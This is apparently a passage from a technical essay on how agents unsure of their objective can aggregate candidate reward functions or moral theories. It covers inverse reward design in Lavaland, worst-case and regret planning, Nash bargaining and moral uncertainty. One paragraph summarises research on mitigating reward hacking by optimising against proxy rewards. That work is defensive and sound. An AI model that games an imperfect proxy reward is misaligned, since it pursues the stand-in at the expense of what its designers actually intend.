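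Normalising last seems better for giving the candidates equal say, because the agent adds up the curved scores. If it normalises first, the curved scores have standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.60, which gives the first candidate about 10% more influence by the variance standard. But normalising last treats the curve as part of what each candidate values, like Armstrong's diminishing returns, and it doesn't solve the zero-point problem. Suppose we add 90 to the second candidate's scores in the three-option example, take square roots and then rescale both candidates to run from 0 to 1. The second candidate regains its influence, but A still beats C, by 0.60 to 0.54, because the curve is nearly straight where the second candidate's scores lie. With an exponential curve, normalising last doesn't remove the effect of a candidate's arbitrary unit either, because the unit has already changed how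 cautious the agent is about that candidate.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem in 2017, when they had to plan routes for Alice's robot. They describe a reward function by a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain, so the reward for a route is w·f, the weighted sum of its feature counts f. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the weights that Alice wrote down, w̃, as evidence about the weights she meant:

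P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · e^(β w·f̃) / Z(w)

Here f̃ is the average feature count the robot collects on the training maps when it follows Alice's reward function, and β measures how good a designer she is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions she might have written. A candidate therefore gains credence if Alice's function leads to better behaviour, by that candidate's standard, than the alternatives would have. Because the training maps have no lava, the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and every possible lava weight keeps its initial credence.

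Adding a constant to the feature counts of every route multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so these credences don't depend on where the features have their zeros. But the robot's route does, because the robot plans for the worst candidate in a sample, as a maxmin agent would. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example with two actions, if we subtract the second action's features from both, the second action is worth 0 under every candidate, and the robot takes it unless the first is worth more than 0 under every candidate in the sample. Likewise, in the three-option example, a worst-case agent picks whichever option's scores we subtract.

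Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting position a value of 0 under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second gives the average feature counts from training a value of 0, so the robot tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met in training. The third subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rewards of all possible routes, which roughly corrects for how much reward each candidate makes available. The training feature counts worked best. The researchers attributed this to the training and test maps being similar, and they expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

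They also compared taking the worst case once for the whole route with taking it separately at each step. Taking it at each step was substantially more robust, probably because they had only a sample of candidates. For each dangerous terrain, the step-by-step version needs only some sampled candidate that penalises it, whereas the whole-route version needs a single candidate that penalises all the dangerous terrains. The step-by-step version is also stricter. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains, and one candidate gives them −10 and 0 while another gives them 0 and −10. The worst case for the whole route is −10, but the step-by-step total is −20, which is lower than the route's total under any candidate.

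The main experiment took place in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but Alice had designed her reward function for maps without it. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, lava produced the grass reading on one and the target reading on the other. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers for each square. Alice's reward function was either a linear regression on those numbers or a set of weights on the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target.

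Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward function literally, both in the two simple versions and with the regression. The classifier version was much harder for both robots, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked the reference point and the step-by-step rule by trying them in the simple versions first, so these results show what worst-case planning can do with a well-chosen reference point. A robot whose surroundings differed more from its training maps might not have such a convenient one.

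They expected further progress to come mainly from asking the designer follow-up questions. Liampas (2023) added such questions in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot collects a batch of new environments, a person chooses which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in each, and the robot updates its credences before the next batch. Until it is sure, it plans either for the worst reward at each step or for the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

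The variance rule also depends on zero points. Suppose an agent in the three-option example subtracts a tenth of the variance across candidates. C is then worth 4 and A 3.6. If we add 10 to the second candidate's scores, A scores (10, 10) and C scores (4, 14). A now looks like the safe compromise and wins by 10 to 5.6.

### The demonstrator as the zero point

Data about people's choices often cannot determine the zero points. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting in which a person compares pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of a run, and the chance of preferring one depends only on the difference between their rewards. A candidate reward function would therefore fit the data equally well if it gave every trajectory 90 more. Zhan and colleagues keep all the reward functions that explain the comparisons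 nearly as well as the best one does. From each, they subtract the average reward it gives to a reference set of trajectories, and then they choose the policy with the best worst case across these functions. They recommend drawing the reference set from the same source as the comparison data.

An agent that is sure of its reward function and cautious only about chance outcomes can sometimes ignore this issue. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst part of a distribution, such as the worst 5%. Subtracting the reward of a fixed reference trajectory lowers every policy's CVaR by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But if the agent is unsure of the reward function, the reference trajectory has a different reward under each candidate function. Subtracting that reward can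 then change which candidates make up the worst 5%.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR across candidates in this way. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's performance, which varies with the reward function, and λ sets how much the agent cares about the average. In their factory example, replacing a machine's parts is expensive, while leaving them alone is cheap on average but occasionally ruinous. With λ = 1 the agent never replaces parts. With λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes does so in younger ones.

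The choice of ψ also sets the zero point. ψ can be the policy's expected return or, in the baseline-regret version, that return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues compare the two versions, using the same 2,000 sampled reward functions, on a grid of white and red squares. The single demonstration reaches the exit through white squares only, so it doesn't show how bad red is. With λ = 0, the policy from the first version takes a shortcut through a red square, while the baseline-regret policy avoids red completely.

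To simplify their grid, suppose the long way to the exit crosses six white squares, and the short cut crosses two white squares and a red one. One candidate says white costs 5 and red 6, so the long way costs 30 and the short cut 16. The other says white costs 1 and red 20, so the long way costs 6 and the short cut 22. The short cut has the better worst case, 22 against 30. Now suppose the demonstrator also crossed six white squares, and count only costs above the demonstrator's. The long way costs nothing extra under either candidate, but the short cut costs 16 extra under the second, so the long way now has the better worst case. Subtracting the demonstrator's cost means a high cost for white squares no longer counts against the long way, because the demonstrator crossed just as many of them.

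Brown and colleagues consider both versions natural and cite earlier work in which regret is the better objective when a good baseline policy is available. This seems sensible, but it means λ doesn't fully describe the agent's caution. Two agents with the same λ and the same credences can take different routes because they compare themselves with different things.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous control, where the agent improves its policy in many small steps. When λ = 0, each step uses only the reward functions in the worst tail and ignores the rest, however high their credence. A reward function's unit and zero point help determine whether it is in the tail at that step.

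### Regret and reference policies

A candidate's zero point can also be set at the best result it allows. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines a policy's regret as the gap between its value and that of the optimal policy, and covers a finite set of decision problems that may have different reward functions. A minimax-regret policy minimises its largest regret across the set. In the three-option example, the largest regret is 10 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, so C is the minimax-regret choice. Adding 90 to all of the second candidate's scores doesn't change the regrets, because its best score also rises by 90.

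With regret, the choice still depends on the units of each candidate's scores. If we multiply the second candidate's scores by 100, the largest regrets become 1,000 for A, 10 for B and 600 for C, so the agent picks B. Regret also makes the choice depend on options that the agent rejects. If we add an option that scores (20, −20) to the original three, the largest regret is 10 for A and 16 for C, so the agent switches from C to A.

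Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a reference policy to fix the zero and the unit together. The designer supplies this policy and a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. The candidates are all the reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy while the reference policy is acting. Liu and colleagues give every candidate the same mean and standard deviation under that policy, and then find the new policy with the best worst case. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst case for a policy π is

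r · E_π[R] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[R]²)

where R is the normalised proxy reward, E_π[R] is its average under π, and χ² measures how much the states and actions that π visits differ from those the reference policy visits. The first term favours pursuing the proxy. The second penalises any change in behaviour beyond what the proxy accounts for. A lower r makes the penalty larger relative to the first term, so r controls caution.

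The reference policy sets each candidate's zero and unit and determines the size of the penalty, so replacing it changes all three. Caution and scale do seem separate in one respect, since changing the shared mean or standard deviation doesn't affect which policy is best. The normalisation applies only to situations that the reference policy visits. If it never encounters lava, the candidates can give lava any reward, so the worst case there has no lower limit.

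Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. It had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy and, in a language-model task, than an ensemble of reward models. This is not very surprising, since the method optimises worst-case return. A better test used 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic environments. The method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Nobody knows a proxy's correlation with a hidden true reward, so Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and settled on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

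The benefit of caution also depends on how good the agent's credences are. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) inferred a distribution over reward functions from demonstrations. In each of 100 random gridworlds, they compared a policy that maximises average return with a cautious one that maximises average return over the worst tenth of the distribution. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100. With their own method, caution raised the average over the worst tenth only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9.

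Bajgar and colleagues ran the same comparison with AVRIL, an older method that is overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. With AVRIL's credences, caution raised the return under the true reward from −22.2 to 36.7. Caution compensated for bad credences, so a designer who judged it by its results could easily mistake a fault in the agent's beliefs for a reason to make the agent more risk-averse.

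## Can one bargaining rule supply both caution and fairness?

The logarithm removes the effect of a candidate's unit. It also underlies the best-known theory of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950. Nash proposed that when several agreements would benefit two people, they should choose the one that maximises the product of their gains, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains. A person's gain is their utility from the agreement minus their utility at the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree.

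An agent that is unsure of its objective can treat its candidate objectives as the bargainers and its credences as their bargaining power. It then chooses the option that maximises

Σ_i p_i log( U_i(a) − d_i )

where d_i is what candidate i gets if there is no agreement. This is the formula for V(a) with a logarithm as the curve and the disagreement point as the zero point. Multiplying the second candidate's scores by 100, including d_2, adds 0.4 log 100 to the value of every option and changes no choice.

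Bargaining theory normally lets the parties agree on a lottery. Suppose the agent can take A with probability q and B otherwise, and that each candidate gets its lowest score, 0, if there is no agreement. The expected scores are then 10q and 10(1 − q). Under the rule, the best q is 0.6, which matches the agent's credence in the first candidate, whereas maximising expected value would mean taking A outright. The agent gives C no probability because a fair coin toss between A and B gives each candidate 5. But if the agent must take one option outright, it takes C, because A and B each leave one candidate with no gain and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It would still take C if C scored only 0.01 on both candidates and the agent's credence in the first were 99%.

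Other curves give other mixtures. The table shows the probability of A under five of them.

| Curve applied to the gains | Probability of A | With the second candidate multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100% | 0% |
| Square root | 69% | 2% |
| Logarithm | 60% | 60% |
| −1/x | 55% | 92% |
| Worst case only | 50% | 99% |

Caution increases down the table, and the mixture in the middle column moves from a bet on the likelier candidate to an even split. Only the logarithm makes the mixture match the credences, and it alone does not depend on the units. A designer who wants slightly more or less caution than it provides loses both properties and must again find a common scale.

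The slope of the logarithm explains why. Near the chosen mixture, a small improvement for candidate i is weighted by p_i/(U_i − d_i), so the agent behaves like one that maximises expected value after scaling each candidate's values by 1/(U_i − d_i). Here the scale factors are 1/6 and 1/4. For a logarithm, the measure of caution used earlier, −φ″/φ′, is also 1/(U_i − d_i). The same number therefore sets both a candidate's scale factor and the agent's caution about that candidate, so a designer cannot adjust one without changing the other.

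### The disagreement point

Once the choice of unit no longer matters, the result depends heavily on the disagreement point. In any mixture of A and B, the two expected scores add up to 10. The rule gives each candidate its disagreement score plus its credence times the remainder, as long as some mixture can deliver those scores. Suppose that failing to agree would give the second candidate 3 instead of 0. It then gets 3 plus 40% of 7, or 5.8, and the probability of A falls from 60% to 42%. The agent's credences haven't changed, but the second candidate now has less to lose if there is no deal.

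Shifting both disagreement scores also changes the agent's caution. If each candidate would get −20 without an agreement, the agent takes A outright, because the logarithm curves much less for outcomes that far above the disagreement score.

People who bargain can often find out what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without a deal. They consider three possibilities:

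- Each theory gets the lowest score available to it.
- A lottery picks one theory to make the decision, with chances equal to the agent's credences. They call this the random dictator.
- The disagreement point is some outcome fixed in advance, such as doing nothing.

Using either the lowest scores or the random dictator as the disagreement point leads to the 60–40 mixture in the three-option example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't settle on any of the three disagreement points. They think the task is simply to find one that makes the rule give satisfactory answers, which leaves a lot to the designer's judgement.

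### Problems with the Nash rule

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and that the agent can choose lotteries. Their rule doesn't require comparing units of utility between theories. Its result also stays the same if the agent divides its credence in a theory between two identical copies of it, whereas the result of following the most likely theory can change.

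When there are two options and two theories that disagree about them, and the lowest scores are the disagreement point, the rule provably always selects the lottery whose probabilities match the credences. A good compromise changes this. If C scored 7 on both candidates instead of 4, the agent would choose C outright at any credence in the first candidate between 0.3 and 0.7, as would an agent that maximised expected value on these scores. At a credence of 0.8, the expected-value agent would choose A outright, while the Nash agent would choose A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3.

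Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the caution built into the rule moral risk aversion, and they come to think it is the wrong kind. In their example, James has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more. Many people in his position want to split the money. Expected value recommends this only if returns diminish at the right rate, but the Nash rule recommends it even when each theory's value is linear in money. However, the Nash rule applies the logarithm after averaging over chance, so it rates tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one cause as highly as splitting the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would agree. The 60–40 mixture of A and B has the same feature, since one candidate always ends up with 10 and the other with nothing.

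One possible defense of the coin toss is that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, their combined donations would still be split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that the two are better treated separately. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, adds that people want to hedge just as much when they are unsure about facts, but the Nash rule doesn't recommend hedging in that case.

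Preferring a lottery to both of its prizes also violates expected utility theory. The Nash rule keeps the Pareto principle from Harsanyi's theorem but gives up the premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility, as Diamond did. It therefore isn't equivalent to maximising expected choiceworthiness, under variance normalisation or any other normalisation.

Bad options that the agent would never choose can still affect the result. Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives guarantees that removing an unchosen option makes no difference only if the disagreement point is fixed. Adding option D, which scores −6 on the first candidate and 0 on the second, lowers the first candidate's worst score, and therefore its disagreement point, to −6. The probability of A then drops from 60% to 36%.

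Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with Abdullah, who must choose between grant applications and has equal credence in a utilitarianism that counts all sentient species and one that counts only humans. On these two theories, cash transfers score (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism (20, 0) and disease eradication (15, 9). A fourth application, for injecting rats with random chemicals, scores (−50, 0). If the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score, Abdullah should fund disease eradication when the rat study is not among the applications and cash transfers when it is. The remedy is to set the disagreement point after excluding any option that is worse than another for one theory and no better for the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that statistical normalisation can use the same remedy, so they count this issue as a draw between the two approaches.

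They see no such easy remedy for what they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people nearby.

| Scores (utilitarian, common-sense) | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
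| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, the Nash rule selects letting two die and giving to extinction risk, which gives each theory its preferred result on the issue where it has the most at stake. If she treats it as two decisions, the rule selects a coin toss for each, and the expected score under both theories is 0 instead of 9. Nobody can plan a whole life as a single decision, so any practical version of the rule has to specify where one decision ends and another begins. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem as long as the scale is fixed and the issues are separable under each theory.

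For the same reason, the stakes can have no effect on the rule's recommendation when there are only two options. Greaves considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. The Nash rule recommends eating meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be.

Ignoring stakes is more attractive when they are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that there are about 10^19 of them. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can require her to devote nearly all her time and money to insects. The Nash rule usually won't, because multiplying one theory's stakes has no effect, but an unlikely theory can still determine the choice. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in the first candidate, which scores A at 10 and B at 0, while the second candidate prefers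 B. If failing to agree would leave the first candidate at −1,000 and the second at 0, the rule selects B outright. Compared with −1,000, scores of 0 and 10 are almost equally good, so the first candidate's preference for A has little effect. It is unclear whether real cases look like this, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't assume that fanaticism is a mistake.

Greaves raises another problem that seems more damaging. If the agent has any credence in a theory on which every option is equally good, that theory's gain is always zero, so the product of the gains is zero for every option. Even a 0.1% credence in nihilism would therefore stop the rule from recommending anything. Under expected value, such a theory has no effect on the choice.

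In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the coin tosses and small worlds. In the 2024 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* they call it "an open question" which is better. The two are close on many points because expected choiceworthiness with a statistical normalisation, like bargaining, avoids direct comparisons between theories and depends on which options the agent counts.

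### Dividing resources by credence

Other philosophers think bargaining works better with a different starting point. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) proposes dividing the agent's money and time between its moral theories in proportion to its credences, and then imagining what deals the theories would make. If a donor has almost no credence in a religion that teaches that saving one soul matters more than saving any number of lives, that religion gets almost none of the donor's money. Someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of charity gives away about 10% of their money, or perhaps a bit more.

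Plant's answer to the meat case is a deal that extends over time. The agent chooses the salad now and, in return, later does more of what is favoured by the theory on which eating meat matters little, such as charity work. This takes account of the stakes without a common scale, but it requires a future decision that the theories weigh differently, and the agent must keep its side of the bargain.

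Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, turn this into a formal rule, the Moral Marketplace Theory. The rule treats each moral theory as a bargainer that owns a share of the resources equal to the agent's credence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome when each theory spends its share as it likes. Because credences already determine the shares, the rule maximises the unweighted product of the theories' gains over that point. When two theories recommend unrelated charities, they have nothing to trade, so the donor splits the money in proportion to the credences.

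When two theories favour conflicting charities, a bargain can serve both better than splitting the money. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she divides her savings equally between the theories, half goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, the effects cancel, and both theories score 0. If all the money goes to malaria nets, both score 3, so a bargain would select the nets. Maximising expected value also selects the nets on these scores, so the example isn't much of an argument against it.

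A case with trapped animals shows how the two rules can differ. An agent can block one mineshaft and save 10 giraffes, block another and save 20 canaries, or do nothing and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. It gives equal credence to Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If a giraffe counts as 1 on both views, doing nothing has the highest expected value, at 13.5. For indivisible choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, and the winner decides. The lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so both theories would agree to it instead. If all of Kagan's numbers were ten times as large, saving the giraffes would have a higher expected value than doing nothing, by 55 to 54, but the theories would still agree to do nothing.

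In the three-option example, the tickets are worth 6 and 4, and no deal improves on them for both candidates, so the outcome remains the 60–40 lottery. The imaginary parliament in Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) would give the same result. Its delegates negotiate and vote, and each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes.

Some people find such lotteries hard to accept. If an agent has 10% credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the lottery gives it a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three people who proposed the Moral Marketplace Theory finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a second version, in which the agent takes whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select. The agent then doesn't push the man, but in the three-option example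 it simply takes A, losing both the hedging and the proportional say.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose to deal with small worlds through decisionism, the view that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should treat them as one decision. This seems right for Jenny, but it means that two agents with the same credences and opportunities may have to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

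### A cautious bargainer gets less

The Nash rule uses each candidate's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so a candidate's attitude to risk affects its share. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a more risk-averse bargainer gets a worse deal against the same opponent. Suppose two people with equal bargaining power divide $90 and get nothing if they disagree. If utility is proportional to money for both, they get $45 each. If one person's utility is instead the square root of money, that person gets $30 and the other gets $60. The Nash rule compares percentage gains in utility, and at an even split an extra dollar would raise utility by about 1.1% for the person with square-root utility and 2.2% for the other.

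Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* applies the Nash rule to a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. If both theories are neutral about risk, the rule gives 60% of the money to health. If the health theory is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share, health gets half when the disagreement point is the random dictator and 43% when it is the lowest scores. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should matter here, since the donor knows exactly what each donation will do.

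Whether this complaint is fair depends on what the square root means. If it means that each extra dollar for health does less good, moving some money to climate change is a sensible compromise. If it only expresses caution about gambles, health loses money because of that caution even though no gambles are on offer. Both readings give the same utilities, as with Hansson's gambler and the bookseller, so the Nash rule can't treat them differently.

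Risk aversion doesn't always put a bargainer at a disadvantage. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the disadvantage depends on how bargainers feel about the very worst outcomes. Someone can be more risk-averse than another person about every gamble except those that might end in disagreement, or something about as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion can help a player when an agreement might leave that player worse off than no agreement. Osborne found that a player's risk aversion can also hurt the opponent in a model where the bargainers try to outlast each other.

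Changing to another bargaining rule doesn't remove the handicap. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule (1975) gives each bargainer the same fraction of the most they could gain, and the person with the square-root utility still gets only about $34 of the $90. With two candidates, the rule amounts to rescaling each candidate's gains to run from 0 to 1 and then maximising the smaller gain, so scale and caution are handled in separate steps. If we multiply the second candidate's scores by 100, the rule still mixes A and B equally, whereas plain maximin takes A 99% of the time. But neither rule uses credences, so a candidate with 1% credence has as much influence as one with 99%.

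Taking caution out of the utility curve does remove the handicap, at least for the division of money. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, found it odd that risk aversion should affect a bargain whose outcome involves no risk. They applied the Nash rule to people who follow Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which utility is linear in money and caution comes from distorting the probabilities, as in Buchak's formula with no curve on the outcomes. Two risk-averse people then get $45 each, however risk-averse they are. If both like risk, they agree to gamble for the money, and either one gains by becoming less fond of risk.

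Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model excludes moral theories of this kind because it requires von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Lloyd considers this a serious drawback and replaces the Nash rule with Position Maximin, which doesn't require such utilities. Volij and Winter's result suggests that the Nash rule could cover at least some of the excluded theories. It also suggests that a theory whose caution is separate from its measure of value would not lose influence by being cautious.

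## Whose attitude to risk should govern uncertainty about value?

A moral theory can include a view about risk as well as a view about what is valuable. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, describes ten hikers trapped by an avalanche. A rescuer can save four of them for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten. Two theories may agree that every life matters equally, while one recommends the gamble because it saves five people on average and the other recommends the sure rescue because it is safer.

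An agent that is unsure which theory is correct must also decide how to treat the risk of following the wrong one. It can be neutral about this risk, apply its own cautious curve φ, or adopt the attitude that the candidate theories prescribe for other risks.

### Four versions of expected value

Dietrich and Jabarian (2019) show in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* that the instruction to maximise expected value, which sounds neutral about risk, has several versions. They represent each candidate objective by a function that gives a value to every outcome and every gamble. A gamble's value need not equal the average value of its outcomes, so a candidate objective can include caution about value itself.

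Their example has two candidate objectives, each with a credence of 1/2. Both are risk-averse, so under either one a coin toss between outcomes worth 4 and 0 is worth only 1, not 2. Option 1 has a certain outcome, worth 4 if the first candidate is correct and 0 if the second is. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 under both candidates and one worth 0 under both. Each option gives the agent an even chance of 4 or 0, but the chance comes from uncertainty about the objective in option 1 and from uncertainty about the outcome in option 2.

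In the standard version of expected value, the agent works out what an option is worth under each candidate and then averages across candidates. Option 1 scores 2, the average of 4 and 0, and option 2 scores 1, the average of 1 and 1.

The ex-post version uses only the values of sure outcomes, and averages them over outcomes and candidates together. Both options get 2.

The ex-ante version first combines both kinds of uncertainty into a single list of possible values and their probabilities. It then values this list using each candidate's attitude to risk and averages the results. Both options have the same list, which is worth 1 under either candidate's attitude, so both get 1.

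The reverse version lists each outcome's values under the different candidates. It values each list using the candidates' attitudes to risk, then averages the results across outcomes. Option 1 gets 1, because its only outcome is worth 4 or 0 depending on the candidate, and caution lowers the value of that list. Option 2 gets 2, because the candidates agree about each of its outcomes, so caution doesn't lower the value of any of them.

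| Version | Option 1 | Option 2 | Attitude to objective uncertainty | Attitude to outcome uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | Neutral | Follows the candidates |
| Ex-post | 2 | 2 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ex-ante | 1 | 1 | Follows the candidates | Follows the candidates |
| Reverse | 1 | 2 | Follows the candidates | Neutral |

Ordinary expected choiceworthiness, the standard version, isn't simply risk-neutral. It respects the candidates' attitudes to risk about outcomes, because it uses the value that each of them gives to the whole gamble. But it doesn't apply those attitudes to the disagreement between the candidates, so option 1 keeps its full average of 2. The objection, in a summary by the Paris School of Economics, is that the method "overrules our beliefs about the correct risk-attitude". In the example, the agent is certain that caution is correct, but the method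 doesn't apply that caution to its uncertainty about which candidate is correct.

All four versions are special cases of one rule. The agent imagines learning some of the facts it is unsure of, values the remaining uncertainty by each candidate's attitude to risk, and averages over what it might have learned. In the standard version it imagines learning which candidate is correct, in the reverse version the outcome, in the ex-post version both, and in the ex-ante version neither. Many versions in between are possible. For example, an agent could imagine learning only whether the correct theory is a form of utilitarianism. It would then be risk-neutral about that question but follow the candidates' attitudes to risk on everything else.

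Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all these versions coincide if and only if the agent is certain that every candidate values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Every entry in the table would then be 2, because averaging in stages gives the same result in any order. Valuing gambles this way is Bernoulli's hypothesis applied to the candidates, and Dietrich and Jabarian think few of its defenders are completely certain of it. Anyone with even a little doubt has to choose a version. Egalitarians have a similar choice, which may be just as hard to settle, between equalising people's prospects and equalising how they end up.

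### Deferring to the candidates

Dietrich and Jabarian call an agent risk-impartial if it takes its attitude to risk from its beliefs about which attitude is correct. The ex-ante version does this for both kinds of uncertainty. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (2018), they gave it a conditional defence, because it respects the agent's beliefs about risk and doesn't impose an attitude from outside. They later described risk-impartiality as a natural default, at least until someone gives a convincing argument for a particular attitude.

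In the three-option example, suppose both candidates value a gamble by averaging the square roots of its possible values and squaring the result. Option A gives a 60% chance of 10, which is worth 3.6 on this measure. B is worth 1.6 and C 4, so an ex-ante agent picks C, as the agent with a square-root φ did. The standard version still picks A, because A's outcome is certain under each candidate and its average is 6.

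Now suppose that the first candidate is cautious and the second is neutral. A is worth 3.6 by the first candidate's attitude and 6 by the second's. Weighting these by the credences gives 4.56, so the ex-ante agent picks A over C.

On this approach, a designer can't choose the agent's caution separately from its credences. Raising the credence in the first candidate gives it more weight and also makes the agent more cautious, because that candidate is the cautious one.

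The approach also needs a stronger common scale. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that values are already measurable and comparable across candidates, which they admit is a strong assumption. The standard version needs only comparable units. If we add 4 to each of the second candidate's values, options 1 and 2 both gain 2 under the standard version, so option 1 still leads by 1. But option 1 is now worth 4 whichever candidate is correct, while option 2 is worth 4 on average and still involves risk. Under the ex-ante version, the two options were tied before the change, and option 1 now ranks higher. The ex-ante version therefore depends on the candidates' zero points, as a curve φ does.

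It is also unclear whether a theory's caution extends to the risk that the theory is false. Someone may think that gambling with the hikers' lives is wrong because it exposes them to danger. That is no reason to be cautious about option 1, which has a certain outcome and exposes nobody to danger.

### Treating both kinds of uncertainty alike

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the usual rule by arguing that moral uncertainty is like any other uncertainty. We don't use a special decision theory for doubts about biology, so it would be arbitrary to use one for doubts about morality. Moral truths are necessary and don't have chances of being true, but the same goes for mathematical truths, and someone who hasn't worked out the 1000th digit of π should still pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if the digit is 7.

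MacAskill and Ord also describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. They find it bizarre that, if the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before she could decide.

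MacAskill and Ord's argument supports taking the same attitude to risk under moral and ordinary uncertainty, but that attitude need not be neutral. They say that anyone who prefers a risk-weighted theory like Buchak's for ordinary uncertainty should use it for moral uncertainty too. The argument also conflicts with the standard version when the candidates are cautious. In Dietrich and Jabarian's example, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 if it comes from moral uncertainty and 1 if it comes from a coin toss, so the woman would still need to know which kind of uncertainty she faced. Of the four versions, only the ex-post and ex-ante ones treat the two kinds alike. The conflict doesn't appear in MacAskill and Ord's examples, which leave out uncertainty about outcomes.

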